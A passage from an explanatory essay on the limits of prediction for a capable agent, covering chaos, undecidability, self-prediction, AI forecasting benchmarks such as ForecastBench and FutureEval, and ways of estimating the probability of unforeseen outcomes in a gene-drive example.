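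The agent could settle for estimates from sampling, but the work grows with the square of the precision. If an estimate accurate to within 0.05 takes a minute, one accurate to within 0.0001 takes about 174 days. Using evidence is harder still. The simplest method is to keep only the sampled futures that agree with what the agent has observed, which discards nearly all of them if the observations were improbable. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximating probabilities given evidence is also NP-hard in general.

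These results apply to the worst case, and many useful networks are much easier. When each fact depends on only a few others, a computer can often find exact answers quickly. The agent also builds its own network, so it can choose one it can solve. But it may leave out a connection to make the calculation manageable, and harm may then come through that connection.

### Questions no program can settle

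Even an agent with perfect measurements and unlimited computing power could not answer some questions. Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* describes an imaginary pinball machine that Cris Moore designed in 1990. The ball's starting position is a number with endless decimal places, whose digits hold the data for a computer program. Each bounce off a bumper shifts and changes the digits, so the ball carries out the program as it moves. It leaves the machine only if the program finishes.

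Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. If one existed, someone could write a program that applied the method to its own code and then did the opposite of what the method predicted, so the method would be wrong about that program. This is also why the universal prior can't be computed. For Moore's machine, it means that no general method can tell whether the ball will ever come out.

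The question is undecidable only because it has no time limit. The demon could find out where the ball will be after a million bounces by following each one. Undecidability is therefore mainly a problem for an agent that cares about everything an act will ever cause, as DiGiovanni's altruists do.

Undecidability also depends on something infinite, such as a position with endless digits. A real machine has a finite number of states. One that has 400 parts with two settings each and follows fixed rules must stop or start repeating itself within 2^400 steps. An agent could in principle find out which, although this might take the 10^120 operations of the counting argument. David Wolpert, who studies the limits of knowledge, told Quanta Magazine that undecidability results are profound but ultimately have no implications for humans. Moore disagrees, arguing that scientists can often understand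 finite things only through infinite models, as when they simulate the ocean as a continuous fluid because nobody can follow every molecule.

### Predicting oneself

Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) gives another argument against the demon, which works even in a finite universe without chaos. The paper considers any device that can take a yes-or-no question about the world and later give an answer. Suppose we ask the device whether its answer to this very question will be "no". A "yes" is wrong because the device didn't answer "no", and a "no" is wrong because it did.

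Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, shows that results of this kind hold whatever the laws of physics are. They would apply even to a device that could compute things no ordinary computer can, or send signals faster than light, and they also cover devices that observe, remember or control things. The earlier paper also concludes that no universe can contain more than one "strong" inference device, Wolpert's counterpart of a universal computer.

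The trick question is contrived, and a second device might well answer it correctly, but ordinary forecasts can also change what they predict. Suppose a forecaster announces a probability *p* that the shops will run out of flour, and shoppers react in a way that makes the true probability 0.2 + 0.5*p*. Announcing 0.2 would be wrong, because the true probability would become 0.3. Announcing 0.4 would be right, because 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. A forecaster can often find a probability that remains correct after people hear it, even when announcing a plain yes or no would make that answer false.

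### Agents that predict one another

The problem is harder when two agents try to predict each other. In matching pennies, each player chooses heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. If each player tries to simulate the other, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on, so neither calculation ends.

A Bayesian player could try to learn the other's strategy from experience instead. This works if the player gives the true strategy some positive probability at the start, which game theorists call a grain of truth. But the other player is also a Bayesian who plays the best response to its own beliefs, so the players need a class of strategies that includes the best responses to beliefs about that class. Kosoy and Pathak's Alice and Bob faced the same difficulty.

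*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem for a class that contains every computable strategy. The players share a "reflective oracle", an imaginary aid that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely to choose heads than tails, then does the opposite of what the oracle answers. If the oracle always answered "yes", or always "no", it would be wrong. But it may answer at random when the probabilities are exactly equal, so it answers "yes" half the time. The program then chooses heads half the time, which makes the probabilities equal, as the random answer requires.

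With this aid, Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In matching pennies, if they care mostly about the next round, each will choose heads about half the time. They will then have accurate probabilities for each other's choices but still be unable to reliably predict the next one.

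John Nachbar had proved that no class of strategies could satisfy a list of plausible conditions for this kind of learning. One condition was that the class must contain a suitable deterministic substitute for every randomised strategy. The class that Wyeth and colleagues use doesn't satisfy that condition, because of the oracle's random answers. The solution still isn't practical, because a program can approach the oracle's answers through a series of guesses but can never tell how close it has come.

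*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that count themselves as part of the world. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe that includes the agent, so the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. This lets it treat its own choice as evidence about agents that resemble it. Suppose two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each can expect its copy to choose as it does, so each has a reason to cooperate. An agent inside the world can therefore have consistent beliefs about itself and its rivals, but the approach in its most general version again requires the reflective oracle.

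### What an agent can still list

Each of these limits rules out some exact predictions. Rare events, hard inference and shifting chaos can also leave an agent with poor probabilities. But the agent can still list kinds of outcome that together cover every possibility. For example, "the ball is still in play after 20 bounces" and "it is not" cover every possible game, however chaotic the table is. Similarly, an agent with a gene drive can list "malaria deaths fall" and "malaria deaths don't fall".

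But the entries on such a short list are too broad to value, and dividing them up soon leads back to 400 facts and 10^120 combinations. The agent has to choose which distinctions to make, and it can only choose from those it has thought of. The conservationist who overlooked native plants could have included them by adding one column, so neither chaos nor a shortage of computing power caused the omission. A more capable agent might therefore be much better than us at listing kinds of outcome, even if it could hardly improve on our weather forecasts.

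### Steering instead of predicting

The most important reply to these arguments is that an agent doesn't need to predict the future to control it. Arguments from chaos would seem to rule out human planning too, but people build roofs without knowing whether it will rain a month from now. Expert pinball players, as Heninger describes, catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up ramps that bring it straight back, so it rarely goes near the chaotic part of the table. Several readers who commented on Heninger and Johnson's essay argued that this kind of control is what intelligence is for. A capable agent would look for plans that work however the unpredictable parts of the world turn out, and would gradually make more of the world predictable.

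Chaos can even make control easier. Tiny pushes have large effects in a chaotic system, so an agent that understands the system can steer it with very little force. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but shaking its support fast enough will hold it upright.

Suppose an agent could nudge the ball on Heninger's table after every bounce, measuring its position to within 0.1 mm each time. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm before the next correction, which would bring it back to 0.1 mm. The agent could keep the ball in play indefinitely while predicting only one bounce ahead. Similarly, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that people could partly control the weather by adjusting their actions every day, for instance by seeding clouds.

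This is a good answer to anyone who infers from a forecasting limit that a very capable agent couldn't achieve much. It also shows that instead of long-range forecasts, the agent needs continued access to the system, because if it stops correcting the ball, the error will exceed the radius of a bumper within four bounces. The agent also has to cope with others steering the same system. As one commenter pointed out, a rival that checks and corrects more often can undo a cleverer agent's pushes, and can base its own decisions on random numbers that the cleverer agent can't predict.

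An agent can also correct only what it measures. If it monitors mosquitoes and malaria cases, it can respond when either changes, but not when a plant that nobody is counting declines. Even an agent that measured everything would need some way to counteract the changes it found. In the gene-drive example, nobody can undo the release, so afterward the agent can at best limit the damage.

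## How well AI systems forecast, and what they do with rare events

Many decisions depend on the next few months or years, and forecasts over that period can still improve a lot before they reach the theoretical limits on prediction. Researchers can measure how well AI systems forecast over this period because the systems now forecast the same real events as expert humans, as well as events in simulated worlds that can be replayed. More capable systems generally give better probabilities, but the evidence is more mixed for rare events, and it covers only events that somebody has already named.

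### The Brier score

The usual way to score a probability is a formula that Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950. It assigns 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a storm a probability of 0.8. If the storm comes, the Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the event occurs.

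A forecaster can't improve their expected score by shading the truth. If the event's true probability is *q*, a forecast of *f* has an expected score of

(*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The second term comes from chance in the event. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *f* equals *q*. A single score depends mostly on luck, so tests average scores from many questions.

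Squared probabilities are hard to interpret, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds convert the Brier score to a percentage scale in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. Always forecasting 0.5 scores 50 per cent, and perfect foresight scores 100. When they introduced the scale, the best human forecasters scored 70.6 per cent and the best AI systems 67.9, equivalent to Brier scores of roughly 0.086 and 0.103.

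### ForecastBench and its human baseline

Those figures come from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It takes some questions from databases of things like share prices and interest rates, and others from prediction markets and similar sites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances.

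In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that a gap like the one observed would be unsurprising if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. These p-values are also compatible with a modest gap in accuracy, and the Institute claims only that parity is likely.

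Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied that the humans had stopped competing two years earlier. The Institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024 and has to use statistics to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although research has found that teams do better. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Institute agrees that its own estimate becomes less reliable with time. In July, the Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall.

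Another objection is that AI systems may be copying market prices. According to Good Judgment, the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. *The copier line*, a pseudonymous post from August 2026, calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were given, and that none demonstrably beat it. Copying a good price is a sensible way to forecast, but an agent deciding whether to release the first gene drive may have no price to copy.

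### Bots against professionals

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids some of these problems in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. It recruits ten professional forecasters for each tournament and hides their forecasts from the AI systems, or bots. It then compares the professionals' combined forecasts with those of the top ten bots. In spring 2026 the two teams answered 99 of the same questions, including how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

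| Tournament | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the latest lead. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually, down from nine in the spring. The near-tie depends on selecting good bots, because a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

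The questions and the bots changed between tournaments, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of better AI models. But Metaculus' *FutureEval*, a summary of lessons from the series, reports that clever prompting can't make an older model forecast as well as the newest ones. It estimates that good scaffolding, the software that searches for news and combines forecasts, improves results about as much as nine months of progress in the models. Both findings suggest that more capable models were an important part of the improvement.

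The tournament's 99 questions are too few to show much about how well bots forecast rare events. If a bot gave 99 unrelated events a probability of 0.01 each, about one would happen on average if the bot was right, and about three if the true probability was 0.03. In a single tournament, chance could produce either count under either probability.

### Worlds that researchers can replay

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking about simulated worlds. The researchers pause a simulation partway through and write a report on the state of the world. An AI model reads the report and forecasts what will happen next. The researchers then restart the simulation from the same point 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a disaster happens in 15 of the replays, its true probability was about 0.015. Comparing the forecast *f* with that probability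 *q*, instead of with a single outcome, removes the luck and leaves only the squared error (*f* − *q*)².

They tested 24 models on a city simulator, a strategy game and a simulated epidemic. When they combined the results and ranked the models, the order was close to the models' order on a general index of AI capability, with a rank correlation of 0.86. (A correlation of 1 would mean identical orders.)

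The city simulator, Micropolis, is a version of the 1989 game SimCity. Lee and colleagues ran 15 cities without a mayor and paused each one twice. At each pause, they asked 25 yes-or-no questions about each of four later dates, 3,000 in total. On questions with true probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, 17 of the 24 models beat the base rate, defined as the average probability of the same event in the other cities.

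The rare-event set was the 940 questions whose events happened in at least one replay but no more than 5 per cent of them. The true probabilities averaged 0.015, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 0.05 to 0.30, about 3 to 20 times too high. More capable models tended to overestimate less (the correlation between capability and average forecast was −0.68). Sixteen models beat the base rate. None beat a constant forecast of 0.05, but a forecaster would only know to use that figure if told that all the events were rare.

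Errors of this size can change decisions. Suppose an act brings a sure gain of 5 units of utility and a 0.015 chance of losing 100. Its expected utility is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5, so the agent should go ahead. An agent that thinks the probability of the loss is 0.05 will be indifferent, and one that thinks it is 0.30 will value the act at −25. Overestimating small probabilities would also make an agent too keen on acts with a small chance of a large benefit.

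Such mistakes barely change a Brier score. Forecasting 0.05 when the true probability is 0.001 adds only 0.0024 to the expected score, even though the forecast is 50 times too high, and the opposite mistake adds the same amount. For rare events, Lee and colleagues therefore used a score based on the logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. Forecasting 0.001 when the true probability is 0.05 worsens that expected score by about 0.21 bits, three times as much as the reverse. That suits an agent worried about catastrophe, although no scoring rule of this kind accounts for how bad the event would be.

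### How much of the overestimate is real

Part of the overshoot comes from how the researchers chose the rare events. Suppose a disaster has a probability of 0.01 in half of all cities and 0.19 in the other half, and nothing in the reports distinguishes the two groups. The best forecast for every city is 0.10. But a set limited to events with true probabilities of 0.05 or less contains only the first group, so even the best forecast will look ten times too high.

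On the strategy game's 300 rare-event questions, the true probabilities averaged 0.02 and the models' forecasts averaged 0.21. The base rates averaged 0.17, even though they were calculated from how often such events happened in other games. Selection could therefore account for much of the models' overshoot in this game. But it can't easily explain why more capable models did better in the city simulator, where the correlation between capability and accuracy was still about 0.8 when Lee and colleagues scored all 3,000 questions together.

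The size of the error also depends on how researchers ask the questions. In a smaller experiment with eight models and five cities, the average overestimate for rare events was 0.151 when each prompt contained one question and 0.072 when it contained 50. The instructions showed 0.65 as an example answer, and GPT-5 Mini gave exactly that number for nearly a quarter of the single-question prompts. With two questions per prompt, it did so only about 2 per cent of the time. A coherent agent would give an event the same probability whatever other questions were in the prompt, so these forecasts don't yet seem to reflect settled beliefs.

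Lee and colleagues also set each model to its lowest reasoning level wherever they could control it, which probably understates what the models can do. The most capable models they tested were Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, none of which is now its maker's newest. When the researchers raised seven models by one reasoning level on 200 questions from the strategy game, five improved, but only slightly. Those questions weren't about rare events, and the prompts changed at the same time, so we can't tell from this check whether longer reasoning would correct the overestimate.

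### Worse than counting past cases

The strategy game, FreeCiv, was much harder to forecast. Lee and colleagues paused eight games, each between five computer-controlled civilisations, at turn 60 and replayed each to turn 210. Their 750 mid-range questions asked, for example, whether two civilisations would be at war on a given turn. Forecasting the base rate from similar questions in the other seven games gave an average squared error of 0.074, lower than the best model's 0.103 and the average model's 0.141.

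The models hadn't seen the other games, so the comparison wasn't equal. But every model also did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5, which scored 0.075. That constant had an advantage too, because the researchers had spread the true probabilities evenly, but the models' forecasts bore little relation to those probabilities. More capable models were better at distinguishing likelier events from less likely ones, yet capability correlated only weakly (0.18) with overall accuracy. The main reason seems to be that all the models underestimated how likely events were. Their forecasts averaged 0.31, against a true average of 0.50.

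A model that gives everything a low probability will score well on a test of rare events. Of the 24 models tested on FreeCiv, Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first on rare events but 22nd on mid-range questions, and GPT-5 Nano ranked second on rare events but 23rd on mid-range questions. Both did badly on 50 almost certain events, with true probabilities of at least 0.95, where no model beat a constant forecast of 0.5. The rare outcome there is that the event doesn't happen, and the models greatly overestimated the probability of that. A low forecast for a named disaster is therefore poor evidence that a system understands rare events, unless it also gives high forecasts when they are warranted.

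The models made a different mistake when the question asked for a quantity, such as how many cities a civilisation would capture. Their 90 per cent ranges contained between 22 and 77 per cent of the results, depending on the model. For results 150 turns ahead, the true figure should have exceeded the models' 75th percentile no more than a quarter of the time, but it did so 56 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of real measles outbreaks in the United States between 1928 and 1962, where the true figure exceeded that level 82 per cent of the time at 20 weeks. A system can thus overestimate the probability of a rare event when a question names it, yet underestimate how far a familiar number can move. The second error matters more when an agent is deciding how much probability to leave for surprises.

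New information didn't reliably make the models' forecasts more accurate either. In another FreeCiv test, each model made a forecast, learned one true fact about the following 30 turns, and forecast again. When the fact changed the true probability by more than 0.05, the models adjusted their forecasts in the right direction between 86 and 94 per cent of the time. But they often adjusted by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old ones.

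The epidemic simulation had fewer hidden details. Each report described 5,000 people on day 20 of an outbreak, and the models forecast new infections with and without vaccination. More capable models did better in both cases, but without vaccination only 7 of the 24 beat standard epidemic equations that used only the numbers in the report. This partly answers the objection that the models had less information than the simulator, because at least in the epidemic, the report contained enough for a better forecast. A model that could run code might have calculated it.

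### Outcomes that no question names

In all these tests, someone other than the forecaster chose which events to ask about. If an adviser had asked the governor in the cobra story how likely people were to start breeding snakes, the question would have supplied the possibility missing from his model, and he might then have estimated its probability well. An agent could score very well on every event it was asked about and still release a gene drive without thinking of the outcome that mattered most.

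Forecasting requires listing some possibilities. A bot using Metaculus's standard prompt has to describe one way the answer could be yes and one way it could be no. The Forecasting Research Institute says Cassi's system writes its own sub-questions and searches for material on each. A system that kept missing important possibilities would probably forecast badly, so the narrowing gap between AI systems and professionals is indirect evidence that the systems have become better at thinking of such possibilities.

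It is weak evidence because a yes-or-no question combines all the ways each answer could come true. A forecaster could correctly give "malaria deaths will fall" a probability of 0.9 from the record of earlier programmes, without considering what else a gene drive might do. The tests so far also cover short periods. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that some ForecastBench questions have ten-year horizons, but the test is too new for anyone to have scored those.

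A direct test would ask an AI system to list the possible outcomes, fix the list, and later check whether what happened was on it. Scoring the list is difficult because "something goes wrong" will match almost any failure, and a list of 10,000 specific mishaps will match many. The test would have to reward entries specific enough to act on and penalise padding. Ordinary scoring rules don't do this because they take the list of events as given.

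Simulated worlds would suit such a test. Researchers could give a model the report on a city with no questions attached, ask what might happen, and count how many of the 1,000 replays contained an important event that the model hadn't mentioned. Lee and colleagues suggest a related experiment, withholding some of a simulator's rules to see whether models can work out how an unfamiliar world behaves.

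The researchers have already tested models on what can happen in Micropolis, using 206 true and false statements about the game. Twenty of the false statements described features found only in later versions of SimCity, such as subways. On average, models labelled 16 per cent of these as true. GPT-5 Mini labelled 60 per cent as true, though seven models labelled none. Some models would therefore put impossible events on their lists. The test couldn't show which real possibilities they would leave off, because the researchers supplied all the statements.

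Wen and Gui's *From Forecast Scores to Auditable Benchmarks* describes WorldFork, a benchmark design that turns a description of a public event into branching timelines. It records how much probability goes to each path and how much remains unresolved, so a reader can inspect the possibilities behind a forecast and compare them with what later happened. But to produce a score, the design still has to extract a probability for an agreed outcome, so two systems that give the same probability will earn the same score even if only one of them thought of the path that events took.

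## Whether the outcomes left out can be given a probability

An agent that assigns a probability of 0.01 to "anything else" needs a basis for that figure. Forecasting tests don't provide one, because every question in them names a specific event. Statisticians, philosophers and insurance researchers have suggested several ways to estimate how much probability to leave for unlisted outcomes. Some of these methods work well when the future resembles the past, but none of them gives the agent *v*, the value of the catch-all.

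### "Something else"

The statistician George Barnard raised the basic difficulty with Savage in a discussion published in 1962, which *G.A. Barnard* (2015) reprints. The probabilities of rival hypotheses add up to 1 only if the list of hypotheses is complete, and Barnard thought no such list is ever complete. Savage answered that one can always complete it by adding "something else", which will usually have a very small, though vague, probability. Barnard then asked how probable it is that a penny comes up heads, given "something else".

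To update its probability for a hypothesis, an agent has to know how likely the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) mentions Lord Kelvin, who calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Nobody knew then that radioactive decay was producing more heat inside it. Kelvin could have given a probability of 5 per cent to "some process I haven't thought of", but he couldn't have worked out what age to expect if such a process existed, or which measurements would be evidence for it.

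In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony advised against giving a probability to the catch-all hypothesis that "something else" is true. Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, called the likelihood of evidence under the catch-all "utterly intractable", because working it out would mean predicting the future history of science. Salmon proposed comparing only theories already on the list. The catch-all affects the updated probabilities of any two listed theories by the same factor, which cancels when one probability is divided by the other.

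Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, give an example in which this works but isn't enough. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests them for salmonella. She expects 1 per cent of dishes to be infected if the kitchen takes precautions and 20 per cent if it doesn't. All five test positive. The probability of this result is 10^−10 in a careful kitchen and 3.2 × 10^−4 in a careless one, so the evidence favours carelessness by 3.2 million to one, whatever the catch-all contains. Then it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive. Even if she had thought contamination a thousand times less likely than a careless kitchen before the tests, the five results would now make it about three times as likely.

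Her figure of 3.2 million to one was correct, but it would have been a poor reason to close the restaurant. Similarly, the agent with the gene drive can know that success is ten times as likely as the foreseen damage without knowing the total probability of all other outcomes.

The inspector did have a warning, because five positive tests were very improbable under both of her hypotheses, while other results would have been much more probable. Wenmackers and Romeijn think people typically look for a new hypothesis because of evidence like this. An agent can therefore notice that its list of hypotheses is incomplete before it can describe what is missing. But it needs the surprising evidence first, and with a gene drive that evidence might arrive only after the release.

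Shimony also warns in *Vindication* that inquiry will stop if we let suspicion of unspecified errors undermine every check on a hypothesis. That is good advice for scientists, who can usually correct a mistake later, but it is less helpful to an agent considering an action it can't undo.

### Counting what has turned up only once

It is possible to estimate the probability of something new without describing it. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, his wartime colleague in codebreaking. Suppose a naturalist traps 200 moths, and 12 of the species turn up only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next moth belongs to an unseen species is

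12 / 200 = 6 per cent

The reason is that 12 of the 200 moths are the only ones of their species in the sample. If the naturalist had caught the same moths in a random order, the last one would have been a new species whenever it was one of those 12, which is 6 per cent of the time.

The estimate assumes that the next moth comes from the same wood and the same trap. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, makes a similar assumption for an agent that starts out unaware of every object it might find. Such an agent can't have beliefs about particular species, but it can have beliefs about whether the next object will be new or a repeat. If the order of the finds doesn't matter, and the probability of something new depends only on how many objects and how many kinds the agent has seen, then

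probability of a new kind = (θ + α × kinds seen) / (θ + objects seen)

Here θ (theta) measures how much novelty the agent expected at the start, and α (alpha) measures how much each new kind makes it expect more.

Suppose the 200 moths belong to 50 species and θ is 1. If α is 0, which gives a rule that goes back to Augustus De Morgan in 1838, the probability of a new species is 1/201, or about 0.5 per cent. If α is 0.5, it is 26/201, or about 13 per cent. The naturalist can use the sample to choose α. Setting it to 0.24, the share of species seen only once, gives about 6.5 per cent, close to the Good–Turing figure. Schipper instead derives θ and α from the agent's choices between bets, so they describe what the agent expects, whether or not the agent is right about the wood.

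Suppose there are records of 200 releases of foreign or modified organisms, each with its main side effect, and that 12 kinds of side effect occurred only once. Dividing 12 by 200 gives an estimated 6 per cent chance that another release of the same sort would cause a new kind. That estimate doesn't apply to the gene drive if the earlier organisms were not designed to spread through a whole wild population.

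The estimate also depends on what counts as a kind of side effect. If a clerk files all 12 oddities under "harm to a native species", they become one kind that occurred 12 times, and the estimate falls to zero. Nobody has a settled way of telling kinds of side effect apart, as naturalists have for species. The 6 per cent also covers every new side effect, from a slight change in the number of midges to the collapse of a fishery.

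### A flaw in the argument

Ord and colleagues start from a different kind of evidence, which is how often careful arguments turn out to be wrong. Suppose a safety report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. Write *X* for the catastrophe and *A* for the argument being sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

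where P(*X* | *A*) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total is about 10^−9 + 10^−3 × 10^−3, or just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so refining the original calculation would hardly change it.

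The chance that an argument is flawed matters most when its conclusion is stated with great confidence. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Mangano spoke of disaster probabilities below 10^−40 in a talk about particle colliders. If the argument for that figure had even a one in a trillion chance of being flawed, that chance would almost certainly matter more than the figure.

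There is some evidence about how often arguments fail. One estimate, from a statistical model, is that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of papers if every paper were scrutinised as closely as those in the leading journals. In hospitals, between 1 and 2 per cent of drug doses are wrong, even though staff have every reason to be careful. Good physicists also made an error in the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, despite the high stakes. They predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 megatons because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

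The probability of a catastrophe if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. It raises the same problem as Barnard's question about the penny, because "the argument is flawed" doesn't describe how the world would then work. In the example, raising this probability from one in a thousand to one in ten makes the total about 10^−4, while lowering it to one in a million makes the total 2 × 10^−9. The thousandfold increase therefore illustrates what could happen, but one can't apply it as a correction to every report.

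A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth or the Moon. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be around to notice if the Earth had been destroyed, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected for this and concluded that the annual risk was below 10^−12, compared with an earlier limit of 2 × 10^−9.

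Ord and colleagues asked how small the probability of the Large Hadron Collider destroying the Earth would have to be if the argument for its safety were flawed, rather than trying to estimate that difficult term. If 1,000 expected deaths were the most that anyone should accept, and the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it would be overly bold to assume that without a further argument. Finding such a threshold is a sensible way to deal with a number one can't estimate, and it resembles asking whether *v* is above or below −720.

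A flaw in most estimates could just as easily mean that the danger was overestimated as underestimated, but the report's probability of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that the same reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't end the world. They reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks balance. This reply works for pencils, but DiGiovanni would deny that unknown effects balance in the same way for a gene drive.

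Separate arguments for the same conclusion can reduce the risk of error. The Geneva safety analysis argued that any tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably keep an electric charge that made them harmless, and that any remaining dangerous kind would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both fail is one in a million. Arguments that rely on the same physics aren't fully independent, so the improvement is smaller.

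Physicists have also tried to build unknown errors into their calculations. Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, compares two methods of combining several measurements of the same quantity. One method allows for the possibility that any measurement is worthless. The other assumes that every measurement may be somewhat off and uses the disagreements between them to estimate by how much. In Hatfield's case studies, both methods typically doubled the ordinary uncertainty and raised the probabilities of extreme values by many orders of magnitude.

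The two methods usually differed by about a factor of ten. Hatfield finds this comforting, given how hard it is to estimate such low probabilities. It is less comforting for an agent with a gene drive, because a tenfold change in the catch-all's probability shifts the tipping point for *v* about tenfold.

### What a record of surprises supports

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity and some nearer events. One of the nearer events was an AI system reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave this a probability of 2.3 per cent, and it happened in July 2025.

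This miss alone is only weak evidence of poor forecasting, because someone who gave 2.3 per cent to each of 38 unrelated events should expect nearly one of them to happen. It counts for more as part of a pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which covers 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, reports that both the superforecasters and the experts underestimated progress in AI. If a rival had given the Olympiad result 30 per cent, that result would multiply the odds favouring the rival's forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 13 (0.30 / 0.023).

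Both groups overestimated improvements in climate technology, so their errors don't show that change generally comes faster than forecasters expect. Nor are the errors a reason to prefer an amateur's guess, because both groups did much better than educated members of the public. It is reasonable to widen the range of one's forecasts about AI and to lean towards faster progress there.

Somebody had written a question about the Olympiad result, however, so it wasn't an unlisted outcome. To estimate how likely its catch-all is, an agent needs a record of how often the outcome that mattered was missing from its list. Simon Grant and John Quiggin have argued that people who have repeatedly discovered possibilities they had overlooked should infer that there are more. An agent could turn this into a number by saving its list before each decision and checking it afterwards. If something important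 was missing from 10 of its last 200 lists, 5 per cent would be a fair starting point for the next decision of the same sort. As with the moths, the estimate would be much less reliable for a decision unlike any of those 200.

### Making room for a new outcome

Once the agent thinks of a new outcome, it has to change its other probabilities to make room. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for this in 2013, which they called reverse Bayesianism. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) writes it as

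P₁(*E*) / P₁(*F*) = P₀(*E*) / P₀(*F*)

where P₀ gives the agent's probabilities before its awareness grows, P₁ gives them afterwards, and *E* and *F* are any two events it was already aware of. In ordinary Bayesian learning, an agent that rules something out keeps the ratios between the possibilities that remain. Here the agent keeps the ratios while its list gets longer.

Suppose the agent realises that the gene drive might spread to bees, an outcome it values at −100. It gives this outcome a probability of 0.10 and keeps the catch-all at 0.01. Success and the foreseen damage then share the remaining 0.89 in their old ten-to-one ratio, so their probabilities are about 0.809 and 0.081. Leaving out the catch-all, release is now worth 8.09 − 1.62 − 10, or about −3.5, so the agent should wait. But if it had given the spread to bees a probability of 0.05, the same rule would have made release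 worth about +1.8.

The choice therefore depends on the probability of the new possibility. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Open-minded updatelessness*, an essay about AI systems that commit to plans too early, points out that reverse Bayesianism does not directly constrain this probability. The agent could take the probability from the catch-all, but then the bees could never get more than 0.01, however plausible they seemed. The philosopher John Earman objected that if scientists did this repeatedly, each new theory would have to start with a smaller probability than the ones before it.

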